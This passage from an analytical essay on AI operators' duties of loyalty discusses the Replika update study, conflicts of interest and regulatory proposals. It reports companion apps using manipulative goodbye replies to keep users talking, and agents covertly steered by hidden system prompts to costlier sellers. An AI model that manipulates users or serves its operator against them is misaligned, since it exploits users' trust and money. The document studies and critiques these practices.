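In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied the effects by collecting 12,793 posts from Reddit communities about Replika in January and February 2023. They used 3 February, the date of the Italian order, as the dividing line.

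| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose fivefold. The researchers identified these posts using a list of expressions such as "I feel alone". They found no similar rise in the share of negative posts during the same period in 2022 or in the weeks around another Replika update.

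The fivefold increase is measured from only four posts, so two more before the update would have reduced it to a little over threefold. Upset users may also post more often than contented ones, and using a phrase on the list doesn't establish that someone has a mental health condition. The researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Of these, 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, and 32 attributed them to changes in Replika. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work cannot establish causation, but it is still good evidence that the update badly distressed some people.

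In a separate experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold scored 51 on a 100-point scale of mourning, against 8 for those who imagined no change. An option to restore the old version lowered the first score to 39 but raised the second to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Imagined losses are weaker evidence than real ones, but the result suggests that an opt-out undoes only some of the harm.

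About seven weeks after the update, Luka let users who had joined before February return to the old version. Some people try to recover a companion themselves after a model update, and *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examines their strategies.

### The case for quick corrections

Operators can fairly object that some safety fixes cannot wait for a notice period. An OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and validate harmful ideas, and the company reversed it within days. A rule requiring a month's notice for every personality change would have kept that version running longer.

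Restoring a version that users already know should require less notice than introducing a new one. OpenAI's original update needed more scrutiny than the decision to reverse it.

An operator can also switch off a dangerous function first, as with Waymo's freeway driving, and take longer over the permanent change. Luka could perhaps have done something similar by immediately blocking sexual content for anyone whose age it could not verify, then telling adult users what it planned. The Italian authority gave Luka 20 days to meet its requirements. Age checks may not have been reliable enough, but the risk to children did not obviously require a sudden change for every adult user worldwide.

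### Conditions for stepping in

An operator that intervenes from a distance should state its purpose, do no more than that purpose requires, tell the user, keep a record and give her a way to object. These conditions would rule out most abuses without preventing a rescue.

The stated purpose of an intervention should also limit what staff do afterwards. For example, Tesla charges passengers $150 for smoking, but a worker who turns on a camera to check whether a passenger is breathing should not use the pictures to fine her for smoking. Waymo already logs every exchange between its remote workers and its cars, and users should be able to see such records.

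The table applies these conditions to an urgent case and to one that can wait.

| Condition | A passenger who will not wake | A new personality for the man's companion |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | To find out whether she is ill | To make a specific improvement |
| Least intrusion | Voice, then camera, then an ambulance | Change the conversations but not the reminders or alarm |
| Notice | Announce each step through the speakers | Several weeks, in plain language |
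| Record | When staff called her, watched her and sent for help | Both versions, the test results and the reasons for the change |
| Way to object | She can say she is fine, or complain later | He can keep the old version or appeal to a person |

When a case is urgent, the operator may give users less notice and hear their objections later, but it should still be open about its purpose, do no more than necessary and keep a record.

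The list needs a sixth condition, that an intervention must leave the user in a safe position. Without it, a lender could meet the other five and still disable the car that a woman needs to reach her dialysis appointment. An operator may break this condition only when it has no other way to protect someone from a greater danger, and never to collect a debt.

### How the five views differ

The carrier view is the strictest about operators that do too little. Under this view, Slade's unanswered call would be a failure of care, and staff would be expected to check on a motionless passenger whether or not she had agreed to a camera. An operator would also have to correct a dangerous fault at once.

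Under bailment law, an unpaid mechanic can usually keep a repaired car until its owner pays, but he generally loses that right once he hands it back. By analogy, an operator could withhold new work from a customer who owes it money, but could not remotely disable what she already has in her home.

On the fiduciary view, an operator may pause a suspicious payment to protect the user, as long as it tells her promptly and lets her confirm the payment. An update has to serve the purposes she took on the assistant for.

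The contract view is strongest for starter interrupts, because a borrower who accepts one may get a loan she could not get otherwise. It is weaker when a passenger is asleep and cannot agree to anything, or when a user's terms permit any update the operator likes.

Supporters of user control would give the borrower an emergency start and let the companion's user refuse updates. They might prefer her to run the companion on her own computer, which Lange agrees would remove the operator's power to revise it. But she would then have to fix its security flaws herself. A passenger who will not wake also cannot use a control. A sensible compromise for the man at home would let him keep the companion he is used to and still let the operator repair the alarm.

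## When the operator's interests conflict with the user's

After an update, the man who lives alone with a care system may notice that it talks for longer in the evenings. He cannot tell whether the operator made the change because he seemed lonely or because people who talk for longer keep paying. The staff who made it may not be sure either, since both reasons supported the change.

An operator has a conflict of interest when it must judge what is good for a user but has a reason to judge differently. That reason may be money, the user's attention, fear of lawsuits or a duty to someone else.

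| Source of the conflict | Example | Can loyalty settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | An agent sells shares through the broker that pays its operator a commission | Yes |
| Attention | A companion keeps a tired man talking | Yes, once someone has worked out what is good for him |
| Liability | A car stops in a fast lane because its operator fears being sued if it keeps moving | Partly |
| Other people | A passenger wants to get out where the car would block cyclists | No |

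An operator's duty of loyalty means it must not put its own interests ahead of the user's. This rule resolves most conflicts over money and attention, but not whether the wishes of a passenger in a self-driving car outweigh a cyclist's safety, because the cyclist has a claim of his own that neither the passenger nor the operator can waive.

### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Fiduciary law ranks the remedies for a conflict of interest, and Lange applies the same ranking to AI. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if she can. If she cannot, she must neutralise it, which means keeping it from shaping her judgment. If she can do neither, she must give up the activity that causes the conflict.

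The operator whose agent sold the woman's shares could eliminate its conflict of interest by refusing the broker's $30 commission. If it has a contract it cannot end until next year, it can neutralise the conflict by having the agent compare brokers without information about which ones pay commissions. If the payments still affect the choice, the operator should stop choosing brokers and let her pick one.

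According to Lange, a conflict of interest is easier to neutralise for a human adviser than for the operator of an AI assistant. An adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so her firm can hide the commission from her. But training can build the operator's interest into an AI assistant's judgment.

### An assistant trained partly on retention

In a simplified example, an operator scores possible replies during training. Benefit to the user counts for 70 per cent of the score, and the chance that he will keep using the assistant for 30 per cent. At 11 p.m. the user says he is tired. A reply that wishes him good night gets 7 out of 10 for benefit and 3 for retention. A reply that starts a story about his home town gets 5 and 9. The totals are 5.8 and 6.2, so training favours the story, even though the operator gave the user's benefit more than twice as much weight as its own interest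 in retaining him.

Removing retention from the score reverses the result, but the conflict returns if managers then test several versions and release the one that keeps the most subscribers. A company that depends on subscriptions will always want subscribers, so it can eliminate only part of the conflict.

To neutralise the rest, Lange would have companies separate the staff who work on retention from those who train and test the assistant. Independent reviewers would check the training against users' interests. The company would also record the basis for each decision that affects users and make clear who was responsible for it. These measures depend on engineers distinguishing what keeps people talking from what helps them, which Lange thinks is hard with current methods.

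If they cannot, the operator has to stop the conflicted activity, and how much it shuts down matters a great deal to a dependent user. Closing the whole system would take away the man's alarm and medicine reminders because of the operator's conflict. Normally, the operator should only need to stop tuning the conversations for retention and go back to the last version that independent reviewers accepted. If there is no such version, the operator could end the conversations after proper notice and keep everything else running.

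Telling the man about the conflict would help him little. He might read that the operator trains the assistant partly on retention and believe it, but he would not know which of tonight's replies it had affected. Stanford HAI argues that disclosure works only for consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and a viable alternative if they dislike what they read. A dependent user, by definition, has no such alternative. Disclosure is more useful to a regulator, or to the man's daughter if she compares care systems before he starts using one.

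### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. Many users leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 per cent, though farewells were more common in longer conversations.

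The researchers had an AI model, GPT-4o, play the user. After four exchanges with an app, it said it was leaving, and the researchers classified the app's reply. They did this for 200 replies from each app. The reply tried to hold the user back in 59 per cent of cases at PolyBuzz, 57 per cent at Talkie, 31 per cent at Replika, 26.5 per cent at Character.ai and 13.5 per cent at Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, and including it lowers the average to 31 per cent.

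About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, the companion claimed it would suffer if the user left, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the user's goodbye and continued the conversation.

These figures do not prove that the companies trained their apps to behave this way. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so some possessive replies may come from how a user wrote the character. That explanation fits Replika less well, because Replika offers a single companion. The result for Flourish suggests that companies can avoid such replies, although it is only one app.

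To measure the effects, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion the team had built and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these kinds of reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Companion's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
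|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people about six times as long as a neutral goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one.

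A minute and a half is a small loss, and the participants, whom researchers paid to chat with a stranger, were not dependent users. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. The experiments also cannot show whether someone who has used a companion for a year would react more strongly or would have learned to ignore it.

Still, the last column of the table is a problem for the contract view, which relies on customers leaving companies that treat them badly. People said they were more likely to quit an app that begged or grabbed at them, but the most effective tactic did not raise their intention to quit. A company that removed only the replies its customers disliked would therefore keep the most effective one. This supports Lange's argument that correcting an assistant's behaviour is not enough while the operator's interest in engagement influences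 its decisions.

### Instructions the user never sees

Conflicts over money are often easier to hide. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 and chooses the $450 offer because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent looks helpful because the user got what she asked for, but she does not know that she paid $25 more than she had to.

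The company can arrange this with a system prompt, which is instructions that it adds to the user's request without showing her. Models generally give those instructions priority over the user's own. That is reasonable when a shop runs a chatbot to sell its products, since customers expect a shop's assistant to favour the shop, but it is disloyal when a company offers an agent to shop on the user's behalf. The leading developers' published rules limit how far a business may turn a model against its users, but a user who cannot see the instructions cannot check whether the business is following those rules.

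In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, the agent picks the more expensive seller because that seller has promised to end animal cruelty, and training has given the agent a similar value. They count this as disloyal too, although nobody at the company profits. It resembles Lange's case of an operator that changes an assistant to suit the operator's own idea of a good life. The simplest solution is to tell the user both prices and the seller's promise, since she may well want to pay the extra $25.

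### The four obligations in Stanford HAI's brief

Stanford HAI's brief of August 2026 proposes a duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. It gives them four obligations:

- They should disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees.
- They must not let the agent steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
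- They should use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
- For certain high-stakes actions, and in sensitive areas such as finance, they should get her consent before the agent acts.

The woman moving flats would benefit most from the last of these. If the agent had had to ask before cancelling her lease, she could have pointed out that the deposit on the new flat was still unpaid. The brief does not propose that agents ask about everything, because that would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

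The duty would apply only while an agent acts on the user's delegated authority, and only to the task she gave it. Stanford HAI takes this limit from the American law on employee benefit plans, which treats a company as a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. The limit makes the proposal easier to accept, since a company that books a user's flights would not become responsible for her savings. But the duty seems not to cover the goodbye messages. A companion that begs a man to keep talking is not carrying out a task for him, so protecting him would require a broader duty such as Lange's.

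A Stanford HAI brief calls on Congress to create this duty because American courts are unlikely to do so. Agency law would require users to directly control the companies behind their software, which they do not. The brief recommends starting with health care and finance, where fiduciary duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders.

Even with a statute, lawsuits by individual users would not be enough, because each user loses little and seldom finds out. If the agent in Riedl and Desai's example overpaid by $25 on each of 200,000 purchases, its users would lose $5 million, but hardly any would have reason to hire a lawyer. Stanford HAI therefore also wants companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. Reportable incidents would include unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious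 departures from a user's instructions.

### Senator Warner's bill

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has proposed a federal law for AI agents that act on large online platforms. He released a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, in June 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill has not become law and was still pending in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarised it.

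The bill would require platforms to admit agents that users have authorised, if the agents' providers register with the FTC. The June draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. It forbids an agent from managing a user's affairs in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", that will cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or that goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent must also act with ordinary prudence and keep real-time records that the user can ask to see.

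Under the draft, users cannot waive these duties by contract or any other form of consent. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, users also could not waive the duties in the bill as introduced. The draft bans the use of a person's data for advertising even if that person agrees. Stanford HAI would allow it with informed consent. The draft's rule is better for dependent users, because their agreement means little if they cannot realistically refuse.

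In other respects the draft is weaker than the fiduciary view. If the broker that paid the $30 commission also offered the best price, the woman suffered no detriment, so the operator could probably keep the money unless she could reasonably expect an agent that took no commissions. Lange would still call this a breach. The draft also places most of its duties on the software. The company behind it must take reasonable measures to ensure compliance and answer for a "pattern or practice" of violations, but its responsibility for a single serious lapse is less clear. Stanford HAI avoids this problem by placing the duty directly on companies.

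The bill also leaves open who should bear the loss when an agent makes an honest mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider might each have an argument for not paying.

### When caution protects the company

An operator that fears lawsuits shares the passenger's interest in avoiding a crash. But their interests can conflict if the law holds the operator responsible for some injuries more readily than for others.

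Suppose a robotaxi develops a fault on a fast road and can either stop in its lane or crawl to the next exit. Only the passenger is at risk, and a serious injury does harm equivalent to $500,000. Lawyers for the operator expect it to pay most of the damages if the car hits something while moving, but much less if another driver hits the car while it is stopped.

| | Stop in the lane | Crawl to the exit |
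|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious injury | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected harm | $500 | $250 |
| Share the operator expects to pay | 30% | 90% |
| Expected cost to the operator | $150 | $225 |

Stopping doubles the danger to the passenger and saves the operator $75. A loyal operator would send the car to the exit. To keep the conflict from influencing its decision, it could have its safety engineers choose the rule based on total harm, without seeing the lawyers' estimates. Legislators could eliminate the conflict by making the operator pay the same share of the damages in both cases, because crawling to the exit would then also be the cheaper choice.

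The answer is less clear if the car would have to drive slowly past people repairing the road. The operator's fear of a lawsuit then partly reflects the workers' right not to be run over, and it would be wrong to ignore that fear out of loyalty to the passenger. Loyalty therefore only partly settles conflicts over liability. The operator also has to ask whether the lawsuit it fears would protect someone or only cost it money.

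### The case against undivided loyalty

Riedl and Desai describe loyalty as "maximizing benefit to the principal above all else", with an exception for actions that break the law. Critics of a strict duty of loyalty can object that this exception is too narrow. An agent can legally book tables at six restaurants so that its user can choose one at the last minute, but the other five will each lose a customer. An operator running a million such agents can make booking nearly useless for everyone, including its own users.

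Agency law also protects outsiders who deal with an agent. As Riedl and Desai explain, a human agent who does not reveal that she is buying for someone else can be personally liable for the bill. If she claims authority she does not have, a seller who loses money because of it can sue her. These rules let people deal with agents without investigating each one. An AI agent cannot pay a bill or a judgment, so its operator should accept liability for it and make sure that it identifies itself. Stanford HAI points out that, at present, an agent that logs in with its user's credentials looks exactly like the user, so a bank cannot refuse a request that goes beyond what the user authorised.

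Operators also owe duties to their other users, so undivided loyalty to each one may be impossible. Suppose two people use the same company's agent to bid for the same flat, one willing to pay up to $2,000 a month and the other up to $2,200. The company cannot get the flat for both. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. A reasonable rule would require the operator to tell users at the outset that it may act for their rivals, keep each bidder's limit from the other's agent, and give no advantage to the customer with the more expensive subscription. If two passengers are stranded and only one member of staff is free, that person should help the passenger in greater danger, even if the other called first.

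The objection defeats the idea that an operator must put its user ahead of everyone else, but it doesn't justify an operator putting itself ahead of her. Khan and Pozen doubted that a company could serve both its shareholders and its users, but shareholders can fairly come second because, unlike a pedestrian, they chose to invest in a business with obligations. An operator also shouldn't be able to cite "the public" whenever loyalty to its user hurts its business. If it says that a policy protects other people, it should be able to say who they are and what the policy protects them from.

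### A passenger in a hurry

A robotaxi passenger is late for a train and asks to get out at the station entrance. The only free space there is a cycle lane, and if the car stops in it, cyclists will have to swerve into traffic. The car could stop safely 200 metres further on, which would delay her by three minutes.

In this case, the operator's interests don't conflict with the passenger's. Stopping in the cycle lane at the entrance would please her and free the car slightly sooner for its next customer. An operator would be tempted to stop there whether it was loyal to her or greedy, but doing so would endanger a cyclist who is not its customer. Separating the company's teams or banning commissions would not protect him.

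The car should drive on. Saving one person three minutes cannot justify endangering someone else who gains nothing from the journey. This is true even where a short stop in a cycle lane is legal, which is another reason an exception for illegal acts is not enough.

All the views except bailment can support that answer, though for different reasons. On the carrier view, the operator owes the passenger special protection against injury but not against a three-minute walk, and it still owes the cyclist reasonable care. On the fiduciary view, the operator should look for the nearest safe place and tell the passenger honestly why the car is not stopping. The contract view supports the answer well because no agreement between the passenger and the company can take away the cyclist's right to sue for negligence. But the cyclist can sue only if he is hurt, so an operator whose cars caused a hundred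 near misses might never be sued for them.

Under the control view, the passenger may end her ride early, but not stop where that would endanger others. Pettit's concern about domination also applies to the cyclist, who can't stop the car or easily avoid the streets where it drives, and who never signed up for the service. Supporters of user control therefore have reason to want outsiders to be able to report a dangerous car and get an answer. Bailment is relevant only if the passenger has luggage in the boot.

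The case is harder if the passenger uses a wheelchair and the pavement further on has no ramp, or if a man has been following her, because she is then asking for more than convenience. A brief stop in the cycle lane might be justified if cyclists can see the car in time and have room to slow down, and the operator's staff should be able to approve it.

### Audits that could show who is right

The five views disagree more about attention and money. According to the contract view, customers will eventually leave a company that exploits them. The fiduciary view holds that customers often cannot tell they are being exploited, so the company must remove its temptation to exploit them. Supporters of user control would expect an easy exit to solve most of the problem. The bailment and carrier views each cover part of it. Bailment forbids an operator from searching the man's stored conversations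 for whatever will keep him talking, unless he agreed to that use. A carrier may not delay its passengers unreasonably, and by analogy a companion should not delay a man who has said good night.

A companion company could test these claims on its own users. For three months, it could give one group neutral goodbyes and another its usual replies, and ask both groups how they slept and whether they were glad they had stayed. If the group with the usual replies was less happy and cancelled more often, the market would be working roughly as the contract view predicts. If that group was less happy but stayed subscribed just as long, that would support a duty of loyalty. A third group could have a button that ended the conversation at once. If this group did as well as the one with neutral goodbyes, the control view would offer the simplest remedy.

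Auditors could send a shopping agent the same 1,000 requests twice, once with the company's hidden instructions and once without, and publish the difference in what users paid. They could also tell some users about the commissions. If those users switched to cheaper sellers, disclosure would be more useful than Stanford HAI believes. Auditors should measure the price paid as well as judge what the agent wrote, because Greenwood's test of a loyal agent passed one answer that did not explicitly mention commissions.

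Robotaxi records would show signs of conflicts between operators and passengers over liability. Companies could disclose where their cars stop after a fault, who gets hurt and who pays. If cars with the same software stopped in traffic more often in states that place less blame on stationary vehicles, and differences in the roads did not explain it, the operators would probably be protecting themselves rather than their passengers.
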